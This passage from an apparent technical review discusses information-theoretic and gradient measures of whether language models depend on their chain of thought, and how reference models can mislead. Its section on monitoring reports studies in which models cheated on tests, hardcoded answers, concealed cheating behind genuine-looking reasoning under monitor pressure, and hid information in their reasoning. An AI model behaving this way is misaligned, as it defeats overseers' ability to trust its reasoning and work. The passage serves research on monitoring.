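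The formula does carry over if the experimenter deletes the prompt and runs the model on the text of the chain alone. The average divergence from the usual answers is then I(P; A | C) plus a gap, so a low divergence guarantees low mutual information, but not the reverse. When the chain repeats the question, the mutual information is zero and the divergence equals the gap, which measures how differently the model answers when it reads the question from the copy. A capable model may answer just as well from the copy, without using any of the steps that follow it. To test whether those steps matter, the experimenter would have to remove the copy too.

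Wang and colleagues use a related bound to justify their training method. For a given chain, I(P; A | C) cannot exceed the average KL divergence between the answer distributions for two prompts that could both have produced that chain. In the hint example, half of all such pairs have different answer distributions, with a divergence of 3.82 bits each, so the bound is 1.91 bits. The true value is 0.71 bits. Wang and colleagues cannot minimise this divergence directly because they don't know the true distributions, so they train the model to give the same answer when the question changes but the chain doesn't.

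### When the answer is nearly certain

Training that rewards correct answers tends to make models very confident, which makes KL divergence hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues found this in a model they trained to repair faulty code. Its KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of its ordinary answers, but not in a consistent direction. They suspect that large values partly reflected the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions, rather than reliance on the prompt.

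Simple arithmetic produces a similar pattern. Suppose a mask always has the same effect on a two-option question, dividing the odds of the model's answer by ten. The KL divergence still depends heavily on how confident the model was to begin with:

| Probability of the answer | Entropy (bits) | Probability after masking | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
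| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The divergence rises slightly and then falls almost to zero, even though the mask changes the odds in the same way each time. Training that only makes a model more confident could therefore look as if it had made the model less dependent on its prompt.

When a mask reverses the answer, greater confidence instead raises the score. Reversing probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 gives 3.82 bits, as before, but reversing 0.999 and 0.001 gives 9.94. The score has no upper limit. If the model was certain of an answer, a mask that lowers its probability to one in a thousand gives about 10 bits and one that lowers it to one in a million gives about 20, though in both cases the model would practically never give that answer. A few such cases can dominate an average over a test set, so it helps to also report the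 median and the share of answers that changed.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) raises a different objection, that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate a KL divergence. If three options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and an intervention swaps the last two, the divergence is 2.70 bits even though the first option's probability has not changed. This is a problem when looking for the steps that make a model succeed, but less of a problem when measuring reliance, because a model whose reasoning determines which wrong answer it gives still depends on that reasoning.

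### Gradients

Jia and colleagues' other two measures block nothing. A model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A gradient measures how fast the surprise of the model's answer would change if someone nudged those numbers slightly. Write g_t for the length of the gradient at token t. The measures are shares of the total:

Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum of g_t over prompt, chain and answer)

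Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the chain) / (sum of g_t over prompt, chain and answer)

If the sums are 2 for the prompt, 7 for the chain and 1 for the answer, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.7. Jia and colleagues read a high Grad-DE as a sign that the model is bypassing its reasoning, and a high Grad-Nec as a sign that the model depends on that reasoning.

In the code-repair model, Grad-DE varied much more smoothly with entropy than KL-DE did. A case with two possible answers, each one token long, shows why. The gradient of the surprise is the gradient of the margin between their logits, multiplied by the probability of the other answer. That factor shrinks from 0.1 at 90% confidence to 0.001 at 99.9%, but it is the same at every token, so it cancels when the sums are divided. Jia and colleagues treat the gradient measures as their main ones because of this stability and because KL-Nec ranked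 two models in the wrong order in a validation test.

Grad-DE masks nothing, so a small change to the prompt can also affect the answer through the internal states at the reasoning tokens. Grad-DE includes this influence in the prompt's direct effect, while KL-DE misses it. Including it is appropriate if a direct effect means any influence that doesn't pass through the written words.

The division that makes the shares stable also removes information about how strongly the answer responds overall. An answer that hardly responds to anything can have the same shares as one that responds strongly to everything. Grad-Nec and Grad-DE also aren't independent evidence. When the answer tokens contribute little, Grad-Nec is roughly 1 minus Grad-DE, so one rises as the other falls.

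Both scores also depend on the length of the chain. In the example above, doubling the length while keeping the same gradient at each token would raise the chain's sum to 14. Grad-Nec would rise from 0.70 to 0.82 and Grad-DE would fall from 0.20 to 0.12, even though no token had become more or less influential. Comparing a model that writes briefly with one that writes at length therefore requires a correction for length.

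A gradient also describes only very small changes. Jia and colleagues call it a first-order approximation to a real intervention, which would take too much compute to run throughout training. Slightly changing the embedding of a "7" doesn't turn it into an "8", and the network may still process it as a 7. The gradient would then be close to zero even though replacing the digit would change the answer.

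They made larger changes in one experiment. A model answered arithmetic questions that came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, and the experimenters altered the guessed number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, by flipping its sign, doubling it or choosing another at random. They then compared the KL shifts that the two edits caused:

(KL from editing the reasoning − KL from editing the prompt) / (sum of the two)

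If editing the prompt shifts the answer distribution by 0.6 bits and editing the reasoning shifts it by 0.2 bits, the score is −0.5. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the score became increasingly negative during training, so the model was increasingly basing its guess on the prompt. Three of the four training methods that Jia and colleagues designed to discourage this kept the score near or above zero. However, shifts of 0.006 and 0.002 bits would also give a score of −0.5, so interpreting the score requires the two raw values.

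Masks and gradients require access to the model's internals. Jia and colleagues suggest using the KL measures when the weights are unavailable, but only the versions that take every probability from a reference model work in that case.

### Information gained at each step

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, apply mutual information to individual reasoning steps. They train a separate model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from the reasoning so far. A step's information gain is the increase in the supervisor's log-probability for the correct answer when the step is added to its input, averaged over many problems.

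In one experiment, Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y, for numbers below 100,000. It got 80% of the first results right, 98% of the second and 42% of the last. The information gains for the three steps were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so the lowest gain was at the step where the model failed most often. A rival method, which trains a classifier to predict whether the final answer will be right, scored all three steps at 0.24. The classifier had learned to recognise the pairs of numbers that Llama tended to get wrong, and adding the steps to its input did not change its prediction.

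On PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions in which people labelled every step, the average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for incorrect steps and −0.011 for neutral ones. Using the gain to classify steps as right or wrong was 74% accurate, compared with 69% for the rival method.

True mutual information cannot be negative, so an average below zero must come from estimation error, which can arise when the supervisor predicts less well after reading more text. Positive values are also hard to interpret. The numbers in an arithmetic question already determine its answer, so a perfect reader would gain nothing from any step. The supervisor gains something only because it can't do the whole calculation at once. Ton and colleagues' estimate therefore measures how much a step helps a particular reader with limited ability.

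Information gain was designed to find mistakes in reasoning. It does not measure reliance, because it concerns the correct answer rather than the answer the model gave. A step containing an error can have no gain even if the model copied the error into its answer, and a correct step can have a large gain even if the model did not need it.

### Mutual information and monitoring

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use I(A; C | P) for a different purpose, to study how much more accurately a monitor can predict an attribute of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests, when it reads the chain as well as the prompt. They call this gain in accuracy the uplift, and prove that for an ideal monitor it is at most √(2I), where I is the information that the chain adds about the attribute,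 in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Even 0.02 nats would allow an uplift of 20 percentage points.

They also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. If an attribute is present half the time and the prompt gives no clue to it, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% requires 0.531 and 99% requires 0.919.

The information a chain adds about the whole output includes information about the attribute and information about everything else. For example, a chain might reveal which variable names the code will use but nothing about whether the code will cheat. Mutual information between chain and output is therefore necessary but not sufficient for monitoring to help. Anwar and colleagues add that mutual information can be positive even when the chain justifies an answer after the fact or contains a copy of it. If a model starts some chains with "It's B" and others with "It's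 C", then argues for whichever it wrote, the mutual information will be high.

Their claim that necessary reasoning always has positive mutual information is too strong. A counterexample is the product that a model always gets right with reasoning and almost never without it. This does not matter for monitoring, because an ideal monitor could predict that output from the prompt alone. But it means low mutual information is not evidence that the model could have answered correctly without its reasoning.

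To estimate the mutual information, Anwar and colleagues have the model write 16 chains for each prompt. They take the log-probability of an output after its own chain and subtract the log of its average probability after all 16. Suppose the output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and seven others, and 0.1 after the remaining eight. The average is 0.5, and the estimate is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. The average includes the output's own chain, so the ratio can't exceed 16 and the estimate can't exceed 4 bits. On average, the estimate understates the true value, which may be much higher for a long program.

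They then rewarded models for raising this estimate, divided by output length. One environment accepted any negative number as a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded only for passing, learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a negative answer, even though it faced no penalty from a monitor. The mutual information and the monitor's accuracy both fell. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the concealment worse. Adding the mutual-information reward as well kept the monitor accurate and prevented the cheating. In a second environment, where the model could cheat by hardcoding the answers to visible tests, it unlearned the cheating. In a third, where the task was to translate mathematics into a formal language, the cheating became less common but did not disappear.

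When models were trained against the monitor without the mutual-information reward, the estimate's correlation with the monitor's accuracy was 0.84 on the coding tasks, 0.48 on the mathematics and 0.08 in the formal-language environment. With the reward, the correlation fell to 0.19 on coding and −0.12 on mathematics. Anwar and colleagues see this as a success, because monitoring no longer led the model to hide its reasoning. But the weaker correlation makes the estimate a poor guide to the monitor's accuracy in a model that has learned to raise the estimate.

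A model could try to raise the estimate by copying its answer into the chain. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it in the prompt that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of chains containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. They don't consider this increase meaningful, though it is about a quarter. Copying has a limited effect because it raises the estimate only if the model's other chains for the same question point to different answers.

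A real monitor will fall short of the ideal one. Anwar and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to elicitation error, where the monitor would misjudge the attribute even if it knew the output. The rest is an information gap, the average KL divergence from the model's own output distribution to the one the monitor expects after reading the same prompt and chain. This gap is zero when the model serves as its own monitor, but any other monitor uses its own probabilities to predict the output.

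## How can the choice of reference model mislead?

Some measures of reliance, like a monitor, run the evaluated model's transcript through a separate reference model, q, and use q's answer probabilities instead of the evaluated model's own.

Jia and colleagues give two reasons for evaluating a model's transcript with a different model. First, a company may not release a model's weights, but anyone who has the transcript can run it through an open-weight model. Second, using the same model to measure sufficiency would be circular. A model is a poor test of whether its own chain of thought is informative to others, since it may pick up things in the text that other models or people would not.

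The circularity argument works for sufficiency because sufficiency is a property of the text. But necessity is a property of the evaluated model, so using a different model to score it changes what the score measures.

### Scores that leave out the evaluated model

The reference versions of the two masked measures put q in place of the evaluated model throughout:

KL-DE_ref = D_KL[ q(A | P, C) ‖ q(A | C) ]

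KL-Nec_ref = D_KL[ q(A | P, C) ‖ q(A | P) ]

These formulas use the evaluated model's text but not its probabilities. Suppose two models write the same transcript, but one worked out the answer as it wrote, while the other already knew the answer and wrote out reasoning it didn't need. KL-Nec_ref is identical for both models, for any choice of q.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that KL-Nec_ref reflects whether q changes its answers when it loses the reasoning, not whether the evaluated model used that reasoning. The score may be small because q can solve the task from the prompt, even if the evaluated model needed the reasoning. It may also be large because q depends heavily on reasoning that was only a post-hoc rationalisation for the evaluated model. They therefore treat the measure as auxiliary. They don't name the model they used as q, so readers can't judge which error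 is more likely in their results.

A question with two options shows how large the errors can be. Suppose a weak model and a strong model both read the same chain, and it affects their probabilities for the answer as follows:

| Reader | Without the reasoning | With the reasoning | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.82 bits |
| Strong model | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.007 bits |

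The divergences come from the usual formula:

0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.82 bits

0.97 × log₂(0.97/0.95) + 0.03 × log₂(0.03/0.05) ≈ 0.007 bits

If a researcher evaluates the weak model with the strong one as the reference, they report 0.007 bits and conclude that the reasoning hardly mattered. But without the reasoning, the weak model would nearly always have given the other answer. This error is likely when someone studies a small model and picks the best available open-weight model as the reference.

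If the roles are swapped, the strong model is evaluated and the weak model is the reference. In this case, the strong model might settle on its answer before it writes its chain, then ignore the chain, which is only a rationalisation. The weak model can still get the answer from the chain, so the researcher reports 3.82 bits and the rationalisation appears essential. This is likely when the evaluated model is a closed frontier model and the reference is small enough to run with little compute. This error is also worse for anyone who monitors reasoning, because it suggests that the answer depended on the text when it didn't.

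### The same reasoning in front of five readers

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave the same chains of thought to several models. The task was to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes, and they used 100 questions. Each model answered with an empty chain, with its own chain or with another model's. A separate model first removed any explicit statement of the answer from the chains. The accuracies with an empty chain and with the one that gpt-oss-20b wrote were:

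| Reader | Empty chain | Chain from gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 10% | 26% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 40% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 44% |

With OpenThinker-7B as the reference, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning would seem to be worth 26 percentage points. But gpt-oss-20b itself did no better with the reasoning than without it. (Equal accuracy doesn't prove that its answers stayed the same, and a model with an empty chain may still work through the problem in its reply.)

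A chain of thought can also make a reference model less accurate. OpenThinker-7B's own reasoning raised its accuracy from 18% to 24%, but the same text lowered gpt-oss-20b's from 45% to 26%. KL divergence doesn't distinguish improvement from harm, so under KL-Nec_ref the harm to gpt-oss-20b could look like evidence that OpenThinker-7B needed its reasoning.

Jia and colleagues apply their objection only to necessity and describe KL-DE_ref as a useful external check. On hinted arithmetic, it generally separated ordinary reinforcement learning from their modified training methods, as KL-DE did. But the objection also applies to KL-DE_ref. Suppose the prompt contains a hint that the answer is B, and the evaluated model writes a chain that argues for A and then answers B. If blocking the prompt lowers the model's probability of B from 0.95 to 0.05, its own KL-DE is 3.82 bits. A reference model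 that ignores hints would follow the chain and give B a probability of 0.05 whether or not the prompt was blocked. KL-DE_ref would then be zero and miss the shortcut it is meant to detect.

### Information for a given reader

The 3.82 bits in the worked example correctly measure how much the chain changed the weak reader's prediction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops a framework for quantities of this kind. It starts with an encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory, which puts no limit on a reader's computing power, the encrypted message contains as much information as the original. But it contains practically no usable information for a reader who can't break the code.

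They describe a reader by a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. The reader's uncertainty about the answer is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

H_V(A | C) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(A | C)

The usable information in the chain is the amount by which reading it reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(C → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | C)

If V contains every possible rule, these become Shannon's entropy and mutual information. With a smaller set, processing a text can create information, which Shannon's theory doesn't allow. For example, a reader who can use only some rules learns a great deal when a message is decrypted, while a reader who can use any rule learns nothing new. A written calculation can also give the limited reader new information.

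If the reader also has the prompt, the relevant quantity is what the chain adds to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this usable conditional information. For the answer in the worked example, the chain adds log₂(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.25 bits for the weak model and log₂(0.97/0.95) ≈ 0.03 bits for the strong one. It would add nothing for a third model that couldn't follow the text and still gave the answer a probability of 0.05. A chain is therefore most informative to a reader that can follow it but couldn't predict the answer from the prompt alone, so a more capable reference model isn't necessarily a better one.

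A private code is an extreme case of text that other readers can't follow. Anwar and colleagues point to an experiment in which a model trained to hide information in its reasoning was its own best monitor. Such a chain might not help any other reference model, and its measured necessity would then be low even if the evaluated model couldn't answer without it.

A reference model can therefore validly measure whether a text is informative to a particular reader. This is useful when the reader is the monitor that will be used in practice, or a smaller model that will learn from the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", so a result should always come with the observer's name.

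Reading probabilities from an off-the-shelf model only approximates this theory. Xu and colleagues use the best rule in V, which in practice means training a predictor, and they require that the reader be able to ignore the text. Usable information therefore can't be negative on average, but an estimate from a language model with fixed weights can be. When gpt-oss-20b read reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 45% to 24%.

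### A confident reader with a different answer

Jia and colleagues' sufficiency score, H_q(A | C), reflects only q's confidence, not whether q predicts the answer that the evaluated model gave. Suppose a chain contains the line "17 × 6 = 112" and the evaluated model answers 112. A capable reference model may notice the mistake and put 0.99 on 102 and 0.01 on 112. The entropy is

−0.99 × log₂(0.99) − 0.01 × log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

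A score this low should mean that the chain determines the evaluated model's answer, which here is 112.

The uncertainty that Xu and colleagues define doesn't have this flaw, because it is computed from the outcome that occurred. The surprise of 112 under q is −log₂(0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits. The average surprise over many transcripts can't be lower than the true entropy H(A | C), so a low average is good evidence that the chains determine the answers. The entropy of q's own predictions, by contrast, can be above or below H(A | C).

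The result still depends on the reference model even when the actual answer is scored. A surprise of 6.64 bits suggests that the chain doesn't determine the answer, but the evaluated model may have copied 112 directly from the chain. A weaker reference model that didn't check the multiplication would have predicted 112. Publishing the share of transcripts in which q's top answer matches the evaluated model's would at least show how often they disagree.

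### Lessons from scoring explanations

Researchers ran into these problems earlier, when they tried to score the explanations models give for their answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much an explanation helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer. They subtracted the simulator's accuracy on the question alone from its accuracy with the explanation added.

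An explanation can help by giving the answer away, which they call leakage. To control for it, they sorted explanations by whether the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone. They then averaged the gain within each group and weighted the two groups equally, so a few examples can heavily affect the score. They estimated that about 97% of human explanations in one dataset leaked the answer. Suppose 970 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 2 points, while the other 30 lower it by 10 points, a loss that just three wrong predictions could cause. The overall gain is 1.64 points, but the adjusted score is −4.

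The score also depended on the simulator. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, human explanations scored 4.31 with T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The same kind of explanations scored −1.09 with RoBERTa-Large. Some of that difference may be noise, since retraining with other random seeds gave 1.68 and 5.34.

One system chose its answer first and then wrote an explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. It scored 4.34 on the sentence test, about the same as people. A system that wrote its explanation first and then used it to answer scored only 0.55. On commonsense questions the order reversed: the answer-first system scored −1.31 and the explanation-first system scored 3.76. The score therefore doesn't establish whether an answer depended on the explanation.

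In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) measured what an explanation adds to a bare restatement of the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator," using a version of usable information. They trained one model to predict the answer from the restatement and another from the restatement plus the explanation. The score is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the answer.

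The scores varied across the four types of model tried as the reader, but all four gave the same ranking of the four sources of explanations. Rankings can therefore be more robust than scores, although Hase and colleagues found that a new simulator could change the ranking too.

Chains of thought from two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, had similar average scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. Chains that ended in wrong answers scored about as well as those that ended in right ones. Most of the chains supported the answer the model gave, but a good rationalisation of an answer the model had already chosen would also support it.

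Leaking the answer could still raise an explanation's REV score. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) took human-written facts relevant to yes-or-no questions and added a sentence stating the answer. The REV score rose from −0.038 to 0.145, and the sentence alone scored 0.147. Hase and colleagues' score was undefined for the sentence both with and without the facts, because every explanation leaked the answer, which left one of the score's two groups empty.

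Jiang and colleagues instead used a small model to find the words that revealed the answer, generated versions of those words that pointed to each possible answer, and trained the reader not to depend on them. The facts then scored 0.115 without the added sentence and 0.119 with it, while the sentence alone scored 0.038. The score still depended on the reader. The facts scored 0.381 with DeBERTa, more than three times their score with T5-Base.

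Leakage affects reference-model necessity too. A weak q can go from 0.05 to 0.95 just by copying the answer from the last line, so almost any finished chain will look necessary. Removing the stated answer, as Pal and colleagues did, gives a fairer test of the steps. But if the aim is to measure whether the evaluated model relied on its chain, the removed line may be the one it used.

### Paraphrasers and mistake writers

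A measure can use only the evaluated model's probabilities and still depend on other models. Liu and colleagues compute all three of their scores from the evaluated model's probabilities, but they use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to reword the chains of thought for the paraphrasability test. They got similar scores when they repeated the test with Gemini-2.0-Flash, so the result wasn't specific to one paraphraser. Both paraphrasers could still have reworded the chains in similar ways, for example by keeping the facts in the same order.

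The test's result depends on what the paraphraser changes. If it leaves the code words in an encoded chain alone, the code survives and the test misses it. If it corrects a wrong calculation while rewording it, the evaluated model may become less likely to repeat its wrong answer. The score would then fall, and an ordinary mistake would look like encoded reasoning. Comparing the original and paraphrased chains for changes in content would reveal both problems.

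If one provider's service fails because of an access-key error, Liu and colleagues' software tries the other provider and finally resorts to simple synonym replacement. A run that switched between these methods would mix edits of very different quality, so the records need to include which method produced each paraphrase. The software's standard setting also generates only one paraphrase per chain, so it can't measure how much the score varies with wording.

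The adding-mistakes test, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) includes, also depends on which model writes the mistakes. If the mistakes are crude, a capable evaluated model may correct them and give the same answers as before. Subtler mistakes could make the same model look much more reliant on its reasoning. Even if one model writes the mistakes for every evaluated model, the comparison is unfair, because stronger models will correct more of them.

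Who or what wrote the text can matter a great deal, as Paul and colleagues found with GPT-4's reasoning and Macar and colleagues found with handwritten sentences. No writing model is needed when a fixed rule can make the edit, as in Somov and colleagues' program traces.

Some evaluations use a stronger model to judge directly whether a chain of thought is faithful, and this is one of the methods in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Like a reference model, a judge that sees only the transcript can't distinguish two models that write the same text for different reasons.

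### An earlier checkpoint as the baseline

Liu and colleagues use the original model, before they trained a defect into it, as their baseline for healthy reasoning. They compare its scores with those of later checkpoints (copies saved during training) using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If average necessity falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the spread is 0.1, d is 2.

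Comparing a model with a reference model can show that training changed it, but not whether the reference was already defective. If a model already writes post-hoc reasoning, with an average necessity of 0.1, and training leaves it there, d is zero, just as it is for a model without this defect that stays at 0.8. Liu and colleagues recognise that their method assumes the original model has no serious defect. They also trained a control on correct, unaltered reasoning, which shows how much ordinary training changes the scores. But the control starts from the same checkpoint, so it may share any defect the original model had.

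Dividing by the spread can also mislead. If the average score falls by 0.1, d is 1 when the spread is 0.1 and 2 when the spread is 0.05. A defect could therefore seem to grow only because the scores have become more uniform.

Liu and colleagues also used another model's scores to choose their tasks. They picked three on which Qwen3-4B scored between 15% and 18% without reasoning and at least 92.5% with it, then trained a different model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Qwen3-4B's scores make it plausible that OLMo-3-7B-Think needed its reasoning on those tasks, but only testing that model without reasoning could confirm it.

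### Choosing better references

The simplest precaution with a reference model is to report the probability it gives the answer without seeing the reasoning. If that probability is already 0.95, a necessity score near zero can't show whether the evaluated model needed its chain of thought. A low starting probability rules out this problem, but the score can still be high when the evaluated model didn't need its chain, because a rationalisation can raise a weak reference model's probability as much as genuine working does.

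Using several reference models of different strengths would show how much the result depends on the choice of reference model. In Pal and colleagues' data, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning raised accuracy by 16 and 26 points for the two smallest reference models, but only by 4 and 6 points for the two largest. The wide spread of scores in Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication tests suggests that general ability is a poor guide to what a model can do without reasoning. Placing the evaluated model on a scale of reference models by its general ability would therefore be an unreliable way to estimate how much it relies on its reasoning.

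A reference model from the same family as the evaluated model is more likely to process the text in a similar way. Hase and colleagues found some support for this, since people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average. But closely related models can still differ in how much their reasoning affects their answers. Llama-2-7B and its chat version share an architecture and most of their training. Yet on mathematics, Paul and colleagues measured a large indirect effect for Llama-2-7B and almost none for the chat version, so using either as the reference for the other would have given a badly wrong result.

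Another option is to train q to imitate the evaluated model. Anwar and colleagues suggest adapting a monitor on samples of the evaluated model's prompts, chains and answers, which should reduce the information gap between the two. For monitoring, that is the right target. For necessity it isn't enough, as the worked example shows. After reading the chain, the weak evaluated model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 and the strong reference gives it 0.97. The gap is tiny:

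0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.97) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.03) ≈ 0.008 bits

The reference imitates the evaluated model almost perfectly when the reasoning is present, yet its necessity score is more than 500 times too small. Ordinary transcripts all contain reasoning, so training q on them doesn't make it match the evaluated model when the reasoning is absent. The training data would also have to include answers that the evaluated model gave without reasoning, and anyone who has those answers can use them to estimate the model's no-reasoning probabilities directly.

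No reference model can show what the evaluated model would have answered with different reasoning or none. Using more reference models, more closely related ones or ones that imitate the evaluated model better doesn't help, because they all work from the same transcripts, which record only what the model answered with the reasoning it produced. If a closed model can be made to answer without reasoning, sampling it repeatedly gives a rough estimate of how likely each answer is without reasoning, and this requires no reference model. An answer that appears in 40 of 100 such runs has a no-reasoning probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and one that never appears probably has a probability below about 0.03.

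## How do task difficulty and model ability change the scores?

Two models can have very different no-reasoning probabilities on the same questions just because one can answer more of them without reasoning. If a test is easy for a model, most of its answers will stay the same when it has to respond immediately. Many of a weaker model's answers will change, even if both models use their reasoning in the same way when they have it. Researchers first encountered this problem when they compared models of different sizes.

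### Larger models and unchanged answers

Lanham and colleagues' four tests need many runs per question, so they compared model sizes with a measure that needs fewer runs, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They applied it to one family of models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same eight sets of questions. The share fell as the models grew to 13 billion parameters, then rose. They concluded that a model seems to produce faithful reasoning on a task only if it is good enough to benefit from reasoning but not so good that it doesn't need it.

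Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They also found that larger models changed their answers less, but the turning point came at a different size. It was 1 billion parameters for the Pythia models and apparently below 7 billion, the smallest size available, for Llama 2.

The smallest models' high scores had a duller explanation. A model that can't do the questions may favour one answer letter, and if it nearly always picks A, it will pick A both with and without reasoning. (On TruthfulQA the correct answer was always A, so such a model would look accurate too.) To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues had each model answer twice without reasoning, shuffling the options in between, and counted how often it picked the same letter. They then divided one share by the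 other:

normalised score = (same letter with and without reasoning) / (same letter before and after the shuffle)

Three invented models, answering questions with four options, show the effect:

| Model | Same letter with and without reasoning | Same letter after the shuffle | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Reads the options and rarely changes its mind | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 |

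After the correction, the small models no longer appeared to ignore their reasoning, but the scores were now closely tied to accuracy. In a linear fit, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original scores (R² = 0.025) and 74% of the variation in the normalised ones. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure is a valid test of faithfulness.

Some of that correlation probably comes from the correction itself. The divisor is close to 1 for a model that picks by letter and close to 0.25 for one that picks by content. As a model learns to do a task, its normalised score can therefore increase up to fourfold even if reasoning changes its answers as often as before.

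The original measure is also linked to accuracy. Each multiple-choice question has one correct answer, so a model that is right both with and without reasoning gives the same answer both times. If it gets a fraction a of the questions right without reasoning and a fraction b right with it, the two sets of answers must match on at least a + b − 1 of the questions. Lanham and colleagues' model scored about 96% without reasoning and 97% with it on ARC Easy, so at least 93% of its answers had to match, however it used its reasoning.

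These results are now mainly of historical interest, and 13 billion parameters is not a special size for current models. The arithmetic still applies to any model that does well without reasoning.

### Corrupting a step and making the model continue

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia and Mu varied task difficulty instead of model size. They started with questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Some edits changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one.

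Three things could happen next. In *silent bypass*, the model carries on with correct reasoning as if the corrupted step weren't there. In *self-correction*, it points out the mistake ("wait, the problem says 3, not 7") and recovers. In *error propagation*, it follows the corrupted step to a wrong answer. The rates for Gemma on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard were:

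| Questions | Accuracy before the edit | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. A language model sorted the continuations, and it classed between 4% and 89% of those with correct answers as silent bypass, depending on the wording of its instructions. Error propagation is more robust, because it mostly depends on whether the final answer is wrong. Even so, the 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample and found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. The scoring had failed to recognise some correct answers that were words or option letters. The order of the three tests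 stayed the same, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

The comparison in the table also mixes difficulty with the type of edit, since GSM8K received only numerical edits and the other two sets received edits in words. Renee Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, using a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult counterpart to GSM8K. Error propagation was:

| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
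|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| In words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty raised error propagation by 60.6 points for numerical edits and by 12.1 points for edits in words. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%. The type of edit still made a difference of 45.9 points on multistep arithmetic. On two other tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, numerical edits did slightly less damage than edits in words. An edit seems to matter most when it spoils the calculation the model is doing.

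The cleanest evidence for an effect of difficulty comes from within MMLU, where the format and the edits were the same for every subject. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. But global facts mainly tests recall, and recalling a statistic doesn't take many reasoning steps. A model that only partly remembers the statistic may accept a confidently worded false statement because it is unsure, much as Basu and Chakraborty's models changed their answers more often when a film review contained conflicting cues. High error propagation can therefore reflect uncertainty rather than a need for the reasoning.

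Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and, as expected of a weaker model, followed more errors on the same questions. Its error propagation was 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard.

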